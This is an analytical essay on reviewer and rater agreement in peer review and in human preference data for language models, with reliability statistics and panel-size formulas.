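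The two committees also mostly disagreed about which papers deserved a talk or a "spotlight", the slots reserved for the top papers. One committee chose 29 papers and the other 25, with three in common. That is an improvement of only 8% over chance, compared with 35% for ordinary acceptance. Beygelzimer and colleagues infer that decisions would be more arbitrary at a more selective conference. But they note that these choices also depended on how broadly a paper would appeal, which may be more subjective than whether it is good enough.

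The experiment had a flaw that probably affected the results a little. For 50 papers, authors replied only to the committee that had given the better scores, which could have made the two committees disagree more often. The conference accepted just two of those papers.

Reviewing did not become noticeably noisier between 2014 and 2021, although submissions grew more than fivefold. Huang extends the comparison to 2025 without a new experiment, using public scores from ICLR, another large machine learning conference. Huang estimates how much of the variation in scores across 36,113 papers comes from the papers themselves, then simulates two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagree on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over nine years.

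Huang also tested the method against the 2021 experiment. With four reviewers per committee, it predicted 21.9% split decisions, while the actual figure, excluding withdrawn papers, was 26.6%. The ICLR estimates may therefore be a few points too low. Adding some randomness to the area chairs' decisions raised the prediction to 25.7%, so part of the inconsistency may come from the area chairs, who weigh the reviews, rather than from the reviewers.

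### The zero for 25 funded proposals

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) reported the most pessimistic result on grant review in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement in the scores, in the written critiques, or in how many strengths and weaknesses corresponded to a given score. They concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. Other writers have cited the study as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

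However, all 25 applications had won funding. According to a University of Wisconsin–Madison press release, some were funded immediately and counted as "excellent", while the rest were funded after revision and counted as "good". Erosheva and colleagues estimate that the set represents roughly the top 18% of applications. They argue that such a narrow range can by itself produce an agreement score of zero, because the proposals differ little in ways reviewers could agree on.

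They also argue that small panels make an estimate of exactly zero more likely. With $n$ reviewers per proposal, the usual estimate of the variance between proposals is

$$\hat{\tau}^2 = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{n}$$

where $MS_B$ is $n$ times the variance of the proposals' average scores and $MS_W$ is the variance of scores within a proposal. If reviewers scored at random, the two would be equal on average, and $MS_B$ would often come out smaller. A variance can't be negative, so the software then reports zero. With only two or three reviewers per proposal, this can happen even when the true value is above zero.

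To show the effect of a narrow range, Erosheva and colleagues ranked the proposals in each of their two data sets by average score and discarded more and more from the bottom. Reliability was 0.37 in one full data set and 0.34 in the other, but fell to zero once they kept fewer than about the top 70% of proposals. When they discarded from the top, it reached zero once they were down to about the bottom 45%.

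This demonstration exaggerates the problem somewhat. Erosheva and colleagues chose the top proposals using the same scores from which they calculated reliability, which narrows the spread of average scores more than the spread of underlying quality. Pier and colleagues took applications that earlier reviewers had chosen and collected fresh scores. A rough calculation for fresh scores assumes that quality and errors are normally distributed and that $r_1$ is 0.34 across all applications. If the earlier reviewers had picked the top 18% by the average of three scores, $r_1$ among the chosen applications would be about 0.21. If they had picked the best 18% without error, it would be about 0.10. With 83 ratings of 25 applications, the estimate would be exactly zero about one time in twenty in the first case and one time in five in the second.

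A narrow range, a small sample and some bad luck can explain the estimate of zero. The 95% confidence interval (0 to 0.14) still suggests that reviewers agree very little about which of several fundable applications is best, but it isn't evidence that they can't tell a fundable application from a hopeless one.

This may not reassure a funding agency, because its difficult decisions are all about good applications. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) describes two analyses of whether NIH review scores predict a project's later success. The first, of 130,000 grants, found that better scores went with more citations and patents. The second found this only for the top 2% of scores. Between 2% and 20%, where agencies usually set the funding cutoff, scores predicted almost nothing about later success. Erosheva and colleagues suggest that reviewers might do better if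 they were asked to compare strong proposals directly, instead of scoring each against everything that might be submitted, but they present this as an idea to study and report no results.

Reviewers appear to agree less about top applications partly because most applications are rejected. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (2016), pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether poorer applications deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time for the top-scoring ones. When most applications fail, even random decisions produce a gap in this direction. If two committees at NeurIPS in 2021 had each accepted 23% of papers at random, each would have rejected 77% of the papers the other rejected and accepted 23% of the papers the other accepted.

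### Close scores and low reliability

The Norwegian data include a real example of scores in a narrow range. Hesselberg and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance between a reviewer's score and the panel's mean, on a scale from 1 to 7. Reviewers for the Foundation Dam, a health charity, had the closest agreement of the four funders, at 0.54 points from the mean, but the lowest single-reviewer reliability, at 0.18. Reviewers for the Kavli Trust were 1.00 points from the mean and had a reliability of 0.26. Dam's reliability was lower because its scores barely varied, with a standard deviation of 0.84 against Kavli's 1.64. If nearly every application gets a 4 or a 5, close agreement doesn't show that reviewers can rank the applications.

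Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework*, found very high agreement among reviewers of European fellowship proposals, which seems to contradict the rest of the literature. They suggest that the generally high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. Similar scores for similar proposals are evidence of consistency, but they don't show how well the reviewers could separate the proposals that won from those that just missed.

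Preference data have a narrow range when the two responses are nearly equal. Raters will agree less when a developer compares a model with its slightly improved successor than when the developer compares that model with a much weaker one. The drop alone doesn't mean that the new raters are careless. A developer also can't reuse a reliability figure from an old dataset once the models being compared have become more alike.

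### Reviewers chosen because they differ

Some disagreement between reviewers is deliberate. An editor may send a paper in medical statistics to one statistician and one doctor, because each will notice things the other can't. Bornmann and colleagues quote John Bailar, who thought that too much agreement is "a sign that the review process is *not* working well" because some of the reviewers are redundant. They also quote Liv Langfeldt, who argued that a panel with low agreement may be highly competent, since it represents many views of what good research is. An intraclass correlation treats these differences in expertise as error.

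Contrary to their prediction, Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists in an application's subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members. The difference was small in absolute terms, at 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. The specialists may have noticed more points on which informed people differ, or funders may have sent them the most complex applications. The study was observational and can't separate these explanations. Putting all reviewers on a common scale to adjust for strictness reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%, so differences in strictness don't explain much of it.

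*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compares what the two committees in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment wrote about accepted papers. The other committee made exactly the same point for only one reviewer claim in eight, and raised it at some level of detail for one in three. The researchers then had an AI model, Grok 4.5, check claims about 101 of the papers against the manuscripts. Claims made by both committees were no more likely to pass this check than claims made by only one. The check is imperfect, because authors could revise their papers after the reviews, so a correct complaint about a missing experiment could look false. Still, an editor who ignored every criticism raised by only one reviewer would apparently discard good points at the same rate as bad ones.

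Reviewers' different expertise only helps if somebody combines their reports. In some of the split NeurIPS decisions, one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The disagreement would have been useful if both reports had reached the same area chair, but the committees were separate, so the paper's fate depended on who happened to read it. Hesselberg and colleagues similarly argue that a grant review process is unreliable if another plausible set of reviewers would probably reverse the decision, however good each reviewer's reasons were. An Australian trial had the same few readers score every proposal in their field, which raised reliability but gave those readers more influence.

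Committees that agree can still be wrong, just like raters who all judge by length, and NeurIPS scores predicted later influence poorly. Among the 414 papers accepted in 2014, the correlation between average score and citations seven years later was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, it was 0.22. Accepted papers also span a narrow range of scores, and citations are a crude measure of quality, so the near-zero correlation doesn't prove that the scores were uninformative. But it gives little reason to think that making reviewers agree more on the same scores would have picked out more influential papers.

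Cortes and Lawrence prefer that a committee's mistakes vary, because consistent mistakes could shut out the same kind of paper every time. A rejected author can try another conference, and at least 427 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 appeared elsewhere. A response that raters mark down gets no such second chance, but varied mistakes are still less of a problem for a reward model than shared ones, because the model learns the shared ones.

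## How often raters agree about model responses

In published figures, two people who compare the same pair of model responses and have to pick a winner agree on roughly 62% to 77% of pairs. If both answers are equally common, that is a kappa of 0.23 to 0.55, which suggests that raters agree somewhat more than peer reviewers do. But the figures are hard to compare because developers treat ties differently and some report agreement only after removing items that caused disagreement.

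### The early datasets

The first large preference datasets mostly had one label per item. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, hired freelancers to compare summaries of Reddit posts. They drew 10% to 20% of each freelancer's work from a shared pool, which let them measure agreement. The freelancers agreed with one another 72% of the time. On one subset, the researchers who wrote the instructions agreed with one another 73% of the time, give or take 4 points, and freelancers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Where three freelancers had judged the same comparison, their majority matched the researchers 77% of the time, against 72% for one freelancer. Stiennon and colleagues still usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover as many comparisons as possible.

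Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Because of the cost, most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor. Each contractor ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which gave up to 36 comparisons per prompt. These contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. The second group's higher agreement is surprising because OpenAI had screened the first group partly for agreement with its own researchers. One possible reason is that the two groups judged different comparisons.

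Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn, so each comparison had only one label. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, later judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63%, which they called poor. They suspected that this sample was unusually hard, because their reward model also did several points worse on it. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed on 62% of pairs.

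### Several labels per item

Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets have three to five raters per item. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement at each stage of cleaning, using a weighted kappa that counts large differences on the six-step scale more heavily than small ones. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw ratings. The filter already described for HelpSteer3-Preference, which removes outlying ratings and items with too much disagreement, dropped 10% of the items and raised kappa to 0.843. Removing the 22% of remaining items whose average rounded to zero raised kappa to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs.

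Most of this rise comes from the filter itself. If three raters chose among the six steps at random, the filter would drop 72% of their items, but the rest would have a weighted kappa of about 0.83, almost the same as in the real data. The filter dropped only 10% of the real raters' items, so they clearly weren't guessing, but readers can tell this only from the 10% and the 0.489, not from the 0.843. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report only the kappa after filtering, 0.89, which can't be compared with any unfiltered figure.

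MultiPref, a 2024 dataset of 10,461 response pairs, has four labels per pair, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in a relevant field. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that 227 people supplied the labels, that about 26% of the labels are ties, and that the official label for each pair is a majority vote. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculated a weighted kappa for agreement between the individual labels of only 0.268, compared with 0.389 for the original HelpSteer2 ratings before any filtering. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who strongly preferred it. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts on a MultiPref pair gave different answers 50.1% of the time, counting a tie as an answer.

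Two smaller studies collected labels to measure agreement. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset, with two raters per pair. The two raters gave the same answer on 59% of pairs, again counting ties. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared trained in-house raters with raters hired from the general public on 209 pairs. The two groups gave the same answer on 70% of pairs.

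In the newest study, *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) showed raters two records of an AI customer-service agent working on the same task and asked which was better on one criterion, such as friendliness or clarity. The raters were six engineers and researchers from the company that ran the study, split into two panels of three. Each panel judged 75 pairs of records, and ties were not an option. Any two raters agreed on 65% to 81% of the pairs in the first panel and 56% to 67% in the second. Mean agreement over both panels was 67.6%, for a kappa of 0.35. Each of the six agreement rates between two raters has a standard error of 4 to 6 percentage points, so some of the spread is chance. The panels also judged different pairs, and the second panel's may have been harder.

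All three raters agreed on 77 of the 150 response pairs, or 51%. The same votes give an average agreement rate of 67.6% between two raters. This rate is higher because one of the three pairs of raters still agrees when a panel splits two to one, so the average is (77 + 73/3)/150.

| Year | Source | What raters compared | Raters | Labels per item | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
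| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | Trained freelancers | Usually 1 | 72% | ≈0.44 |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to prompts | About 40 screened contractors | Usually 1 | 73% | ≈0.45 |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to prompts | Unscreened contractors | – | 77% | ≈0.55 |
| 2022 | Bai and colleagues | Chat responses | Crowdworkers and researchers | 1 | 63% | ≈0.26 |
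| 2023 | *Safe RLHF* | Overall preference | Crowdworkers | – | 62% | ≈0.23 |
| 2024 | Zhang and colleagues | MultiPref | Crowdworkers and experts | 4 | – | 0.27 (weighted) |
| 2024 | Zhang and colleagues | HelpSteer2, scores for each response | Paid raters | 3–5 | – | 0.39 (weighted) |
| 2024 | Yan and colleagues | Answers to prompts | Trained and outside raters | 1 per group | 70%, ties count | ≈0.55 |
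| 2025 | Wang and colleagues | HelpSteer2-Preference | Paid raters | 3–5 | – | 0.49 (weighted) |
| 2025 | Wang and colleagues | HelpSteer3-Preference | Specialists by subject | 3–5 | – | 0.89 (weighted, after filtering) |
| 2025 | Dsouza and Kovatchev | Chat responses | Graduate course members | 2 | 59%, ties count | 0.40 (weighted) |
| 2026 | Chang and colleagues | Records of an agent's work | Engineers and researchers | 3 | 68% | 0.35 |

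The sign ≈ marks a kappa converted from the agreement rate, on the assumption that either response is equally likely to win.

### Close pairs and ties

Agreement depends heavily on how different the two responses are. The researchers in the summary project agreed on about 65% of comparisons when both summaries came from the same trained model, and on about 80% when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. The same researchers therefore had a kappa of about 0.3 on the first kind of comparison and 0.6 on the second.

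Similarity between the paired responses may explain part of Anthropic's low figure. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) measured this similarity by turning each response into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They found that the two responses in a pair are much more alike in Anthropic's dataset than in UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labeled. Bai and colleagues had already excluded comparisons for which the crowdworker reported only the weakest preference, so agreement on all the comparisons would probably have been below 63%.

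Jha found no effect of this kind in MultiPref. Expert and crowd labels differed on 48% of pairs from closely matched models and on 51% of pairs from models far apart in quality. But a strong model and a weak one can answer an easy question equally well, so the gap between two models is a poor measure of the gap between their responses. The analysis also includes items on which the two experts disagreed, about half the dataset. An arbitrary tie-breaking rule decided the expert label for those items, which could easily hide a moderate effect.

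Raters have some idea of which items are hard, but they sometimes disagree even when both feel certain. In the PADMÉ study, two raters agreed 78% of the time when both felt certain, compared with 61% when at least one was unsure.

When raters can declare ties, ties account for much of the disagreement. In the table below, the last two rows include only items on which the members of each group agreed with one another. MT-Bench is a set of test questions for chat models. Its creators and outside experts judged some of the same responses.

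| Who judged the same pairs | Different answers | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| Two members of a graduate course | 41% | 19% |
| Trained and outside raters | 30% | 4.5% |
| Experts and crowdworkers, MultiPref | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| Creators and outside experts, MT-Bench | 30.5% | 8.5% |

Agreement on the 209 pairs from Yan and colleagues ranges from 70% to about 92%, depending on how ties are treated. The two groups agreed on 70% of all pairs, or on 77% "when only considering G/B samples", meaning those judged good or bad rather than the same. In that subset, they chose opposite winners 6.5% of the time. The remaining 16.5% must be pairs that one group called a tie. Leaving those out too, the groups picked the same winner about 92% of the time. If both groups had been forced to choose, and had guessed wherever they saw a tie, they would have agreed on about 74% of all pairs.

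The number of possible answers matters for the same reason. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters chose the best of four responses and agreed with the researchers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Guessing would give 25% agreement, so the kappas are about 0.17 and 0.28. With only two responses to choose from, the same kappas would correspond to 59% and 64% agreement. The 59% agreement that Dsouza and Kovatchev found with ties allowed is better than 59% on a forced choice between two responses, because their kappa of 0.40 corresponds to 70% agreement on a forced choice.

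### Instructions, subject and expertise

More specific questions tend to get more consistent answers. When the *Safe RLHF* crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately rather than giving one overall preference, agreement rose from 62% to 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety. A single overall question requires each rater to weigh helpfulness against risk, and raters weigh them differently. Separate questions leave that trade-off to the developer.

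Discussion also raises agreement. The researchers in the summary project agreed on 73% of comparisons without discussion and on about 95% of those they had talked over. The two figures can't be compared because the judgments were no longer independent after discussion.

It is less clear whether raters agree more when they compare two responses than when they score each one separately. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, the same people did both for the same pairs, at different times. Agreement about the winner was almost the same, with a kappa of 0.40 for direct comparisons and 0.38 for winners worked out from the scores. But most pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format did not cause it in the other, and individual raters gave the same answer in both formats only 60% of the time. HelpSteer2, by contrast, reports higher agreement for direct comparisons, with a kappa of 0.49, than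 for differences between scores, with 0.39, although the two used different scales.

The type of prompt matters because some prompts leave more room for taste. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response takes 356 words and the other 53, and nothing in the prompt settles which length is better. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 items from each dataset on which raters disagreed and listed the likely causes, often several per item:

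| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Matters of taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two refusals worded differently | 20% | 0% |

These percentages are uncertain, since the researchers' own kappa when they assigned the causes was just under 0.6. But the percentages suggest that developers could prevent some disagreement by stating in the instructions how long an answer should be, or by leaving out prompts with several reasonable readings.

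Differences in agreement between subject areas are harder to establish. In HelpSteer3-Preference's filtered data, kappa is 0.89 to 0.90 for general, science and programming items and 0.86 for items in languages other than English. The raters for the other languages came from a separate company and more often gave only slight preferences. Their ratings therefore vary less, which lowers kappa even if the raters are just as close to one another, as happened with the Norwegian health charity's grant scores.

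Expertise does not reliably raise agreement. About a quarter of MultiPref answers are ties, so two raters would agree by chance about 35% of the time. The experts' 49.9% agreement is therefore a kappa of a little over 0.2, no better than for the dataset as a whole. "Expert" here means having a graduate degree, which does little to help someone judge a response about a necklace. But the researchers in the summary project, who knew the task best, also agreed with each other about as often as the freelancers did. Specialist grant reviewers in Norway even disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Agreement figures can't show whether experts are right more often, as they may be when a response contains a subtle mistake.

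### On the same scale as peer review

Comparing the raters' kappas of 0.23 to 0.55 with the single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.15 to 0.37 in grant review makes the raters look worse than they are. A reviewer's score, unlike a rater's vote, reflects how much better one proposal is than another, and reducing scores to votes lowers the coefficient.

A fairer method is to work out how often grant reviewers would agree if they were raters. Suppose two reviewers score the same two proposals, and each score counts only towards picking a winner. If quality and errors are normally distributed, the probability that both reviewers pick the same winner is

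$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r_1)}{\pi}$$

An $r_1$ of 0.15 gives 55% agreement, and 0.37 gives 62%. The average for journal reviewers, 0.34, gives 61%. The corresponding kappas range from 0.10 to 0.24. The most consistent grant reviewers would agree about as often as the *Safe RLHF* crowdworkers did on their overall preference. That is the lowest two-way figure in the table of datasets. Differences in strictness cancel out when one reviewer judges both proposals. They made up about 9% of the variance in scores at NeurIPS in 2014, and removing them adds only about one percentage point of agreement.

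Raters seem to agree more than peer reviewers do, partly because of how employers choose and manage them. Stiennon and colleagues kept only freelancers who agreed with them often enough during training, gave feedback on disagreements and dismissed the weakest performers. When they measured agreement with researchers, they also left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent. Editors, by contrast, often pick reviewers who will notice different things.

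The advantage also seems to disappear on some tasks. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 single responses, about five people per response. Krippendorff's alpha between one person and the average of the others was 0.32. An average is steadier than one person's score, so the reliability of a single rater works out lower, at roughly 0.2, which is well within the range for grant reviewers.

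Agreement probably depends more on how close the items are than on who judges them. It was 15 points higher when raters compared a model's summary with a person's than when they compared two summaries by the same model, while the gap in agreement between journal reviewers and the PADMÉ raters is about 7 points. A developer who wants to know how reliable a new set of labels is therefore has to have at least two raters label some of the same new items, and measure their agreement before filtering.

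## How reliability grows with the size of the panel

Once two raters have judged the same items, a developer can estimate how reliable a larger panel would be. For scores, the usual formula is one that the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. For two-way choices, the calculation goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Both methods assume that raters make mistakes independently, and both overestimate reliability when raters tend to make the same mistakes.

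### From one rater to many

Averaging the scores of $k$ raters leaves the variance between items, $\tau^2$, unchanged, because they all judge the same quality. If their errors are independent, the error variance falls from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/k$, and the reliability of the average is

$$r_k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/k} = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

The second form follows from multiplying top and bottom by $k$ and dividing both by the total variance, $\tau^2 + \sigma^2$. At an $r_1$ of 0.34, the average for journal reviewers, three raters give 1.02/1.68, or 0.61. Solving for the number of raters gives

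$$k = \frac{r_k}{1 - r_k} \times \frac{1 - r_1}{r_1}$$

The first factor is 1 for a target of 0.5, 4 for 0.8 and 9 for 0.9. Raising reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore takes four times as many raters, regardless of who the raters are.

| Single-rater reliability | Example | Three raters | Five raters | Raters for 0.5 | Raters for 0.8 | Raters for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.077 | A set of 48 NIH proposals, described below | 0.20 | 0.29 | 12 | 48 | 108 |
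| 0.15 | Lowest figure for grant reviewers | 0.35 | 0.47 | 6 | 23 | 51 |
| 0.26 | Raters who agree on 63% of pairs | 0.51 | 0.64 | 3 | 12 | 26 |
| 0.34 | Journal reviewers | 0.61 | 0.72 | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 0.46 | Raters who agree on 73% of pairs | 0.72 | 0.81 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.60 | Raters who agree on 80% of pairs | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

In the rows for pairs, each vote counts as 0 or 1, so the panel's average is the share of votes for one response.

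Panel reliability is also the expected correlation between the average ratings of two separate panels of the same size. If quality and errors are normally distributed, two panels with a reliability of 0.5 would put a random pair of items in the same order 67% of the time. This rises to 80% at a reliability of 0.8 and 86% at 0.9.

The Spearman–Brown formula works well on real ratings. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) collected two sets of 13 new ratings for each of the 353 word pairs in WordSim-353, which people score for similarity from 1 to 10. Reliability between the two sets was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. The formula predicts 0.946 from the single-rating figure. Predictions from only two ratings per pair were also close to the measured values for every panel size up to 13, so a developer can use two ratings per item to estimate the reliability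 of a larger panel before paying for one.

The number of raters needed depends on the task and has to be recalculated when the task changes. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how to represent meaning, a reliability of 0.90 would require about 14 raters per item when items are rated out of context and 25 to 29 when they are rated in context. These panel sizes imply single-rater reliabilities of about 0.39 and 0.25, respectively.

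Each extra rater also adds less reliability than the one before. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council raised the number of assessors for its Ideas Grants from four to five. Its *Report of the work of the Peer Review Analysis Committee* puts the extra work at another 136 people and 7,905 hours of reviewing. The report doesn't give $r_1$ for these grants, but it was between 0.32 and 0.42 for another of the council's schemes. If it were 0.34 for the Ideas Grants, a fifth assessor would raise reliability from 0.67 to 0.72.

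### Forty-eight reviewers for one proposal

Few studies have enough reviews per proposal to measure a low reliability well. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) uses 412 scientists' reviews of 48 proposals for R01 grants, a major type of NIH research grant. Each scientist read three proposals, so each proposal had 25.8 reviews on average, and all had at least 21. The NIH had funded half of the proposals at the first attempt. The other half were original versions that it had turned down and later funded after revision. The reviews came from an experiment on bias in which the researchers replaced the applicants' names with invented ones.

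For Overall Impact, the score that counts most towards funding, Forscher and colleagues estimate a reliability of 0.2 with three reviewers and 0.5 with twelve. Both figures imply an $r_1$ of 1/13, or about 0.08. A reliability of 0.8 would then take about 48 reviewers. Two separate panels of the usual three reviewers would put a random pair of these proposals in the same order only 56% of the time.

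Some criteria were harder to judge than others. For Significance, a reliability of 0.5 takes 17 reviewers if only the ranking matters and 21 if the scores themselves matter. Reviewers agreed most about the Investigator, and three of them reached a reliability of 0.35 for the ranking. Forscher and colleagues suspect that the reviewers were counting publications and past grants, which is reliable but not necessarily valid. Choosing the longer of two responses is a similar shortcut. The written reviews had even less in common. Forscher and colleagues counted words in nine categories, such as praise and negation, and found that it would take at least 86 reviewers for the counts to reach a reliability of 0.5. They concede that counting words is a crude way to compare reviews.

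The $r_1$ of 0.08 is surprisingly low, since Erosheva and colleagues found 0.34 in another set of NIH proposals. The NIH eventually funded all 48 proposals, so their quality varied less than usual. But to explain the whole gap, the standard deviation of quality would have to be only about 40% of that in the other set. That seems too small, because the two halves of this set had received quite different scores from the NIH, with means of 1.9 and 3.9 on a scale where 1 is best. The reviewers also saw only three proposals each, which gave them little chance to calibrate their scores and may have lowered $r_1$ further. In the real process, reviewers discuss their differences before they settle on a score, and Forscher and colleagues accept that this may raise reliability. The estimate of 48 reviewers therefore applies to this set of proposals under these conditions, and a typical NIH competition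 would probably need fewer.

Forscher and colleagues consider a reliability of 0.5 a reasonable minimum for any funder. If funders can't pay for enough reviews to reach it, they suggest drawing lots among the methodologically sound proposals.

### Thirty-eight thousand reviewers, or five

Two other studies of panel size reach wildly different numbers. Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008), in *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*, asked how many reviewers it takes to pin down a proposal's average score. For a 95% confidence interval that extends $L$ points either side of the average, the number is

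$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{L}\right)^2$$

With a standard deviation of 1 point, four reviewers are enough for an $L$ of about 1, but an $L$ of 0.1 requires 384 and an $L$ of 0.01 requires about 38,000. At the time, the NIH averaged scores from 1.0 to 5.0 and kept two decimal places, and funding could depend on a difference of 0.01. The standard deviation comes from undergraduates who rated ten short film proposals, since nobody had collected suitable scores from scientists.

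The figure of 38,000 raters is a poor guide to panel size, though it is a fair criticism of scoring to two decimal places. If the true quality of two proposals differs by only 0.01 points, a funder loses almost nothing by choosing the worse one. The Spearman–Brown formula accounts for this by comparing the rating error with the actual spread of quality.

Kaplan and colleagues also tracked the rankings of five film proposals as they added students one at a time. The rankings changed often at first, and one proposal rose from near the bottom to settle in first place after 25 students. But the final averages ranged only from 3.46 to 3.64. With 40 students, each average has a standard error of about 0.16, nearly as large as the gap between the highest and lowest averages. The ranking probably settled only because one more student hardly changes an average over 25 students, so the final order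 may be as arbitrary as the early ones.

*Menage a Quoi* (Snell, 2015) recommends five reviewers per application. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research collected nine independent scores for each of 100 postdoctoral fellowship applications. Snell drew from these scores at random to simulate panels of 1 to 21 reviewers and recorded which applications would win at success rates from 5% to 50%. He then compared the winners at each panel size with those chosen after adding one more reviewer. Beyond four or five reviewers, agreement between the two sets of winners (kappa) was at least 0.61 at every success rate, and the gains had levelled off.

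However, each larger panel in this comparison appears to keep all the scores of the smaller one, so the two would agree even if reviewers scored at random. The average of four random scores correlates at 0.89 with the average of the same four plus a fifth. If half the applications win, this overlap alone gives a kappa of 0.70. With random scores, kappa also levels off at around four or five reviewers. This method would therefore have suggested about five reviewers however reliable they were, though five may still be a sensible compromise.

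In Snell's simulations with five reviewers and a success rate of 15%, about 60% of applications had almost no chance. The other 40% depended on luck, winning in some simulations and losing in others, and no group of applications won nearly every time. Extra reviewers would make more difference to that 40% than to the rest.

### Majority votes

When raters choose between two responses, the developer usually keeps the majority's choice. If each rater is right with probability $p$ on every item and their errors are independent, a majority of an odd number $k$ is right with probability

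$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{k-j}$$

The majority of a three-rater panel is right with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, the chance that all three are right plus the chance that exactly two are. Under the same assumptions, pairwise agreement determines $p$, so a developer can calculate a panel's accuracy from the agreement rate without knowing any correct answers.

| Pairwise agreement | One rater right | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of seven |
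|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 70% | 78% | 84% | 87% |
| 63% | 75.5% | 85% | 90% | 93% |
| 68% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| 73% | 84% | 93% | 97% | 98% |
| 80% | 89% | 96% | 99% | over 99% |

Most published agreement rates for preference data lie between the second and last rows. Raters who agree on 73% of pairs need a panel of three to get more than 90% of items right, and raters who agree on 63% need five. *Crowd Labeling* (2013), a survey of ways to combine labels, notes that adding raters helps more when each is right 70% of the time than when each is right 90%. Going from 3 to 11 raters raises the majority's accuracy from 78% to 92% in the first case, but only from 97% to nearly 100% in the second.

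If the developer breaks ties by tossing a coin, the majority vote of two raters is right exactly as often as one rater alone. For the same reason, a panel of four is no more accurate than a panel of three. A second rater is still useful for measuring agreement between raters.

Wong and Paritosh observe that no general formula exists for the reliability of majority votes. Under the assumptions above, though, the kappa between the majority votes of two separate panels is $(2P_k - 1)^2$. For panels of three raters who agree on 73% of pairs, this kappa is 0.74, close to the reliability of 0.72 that the Spearman–Brown formula gives for the average of three votes.

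*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a paper from OpenAI, provides data for a rough check of the formula. One freelancer matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and a majority of three did so 77% of the time. The formula predicts 78% for the majority, after allowing for the researchers' own errors, estimated from their 73% agreement with one another. The freelancers' errors were therefore probably close to independent of one another, though this comparison could not detect errors that the researchers shared, such as an excessive preference for longer summaries.

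The formula also assumes equally good raters. *The Calculus of Committee Composition* warns funders that adding reviewers may not help if the extra ones are worse than those on a smaller expert panel. Suppose one rater is right 84% of the time and a developer adds two who are right 65% of the time. The majority is then right only 80% of the time, and each label costs three times as much.

### Errors that raters share

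Raters can make the same mistakes without talking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret vote stops people from influencing one another but does not make their votes statistically independent. The voters may have seen the same misleading evidence, learned the same concepts or worked in the same noisy room.

Suppose the errors of any two raters on the same item have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of the panel's average then has a variance of

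$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Adding raters shrinks the second term but not the first, so as the panel grows, the share of variance that comes from real quality approaches a ceiling of $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + \rho\sigma^2)$.

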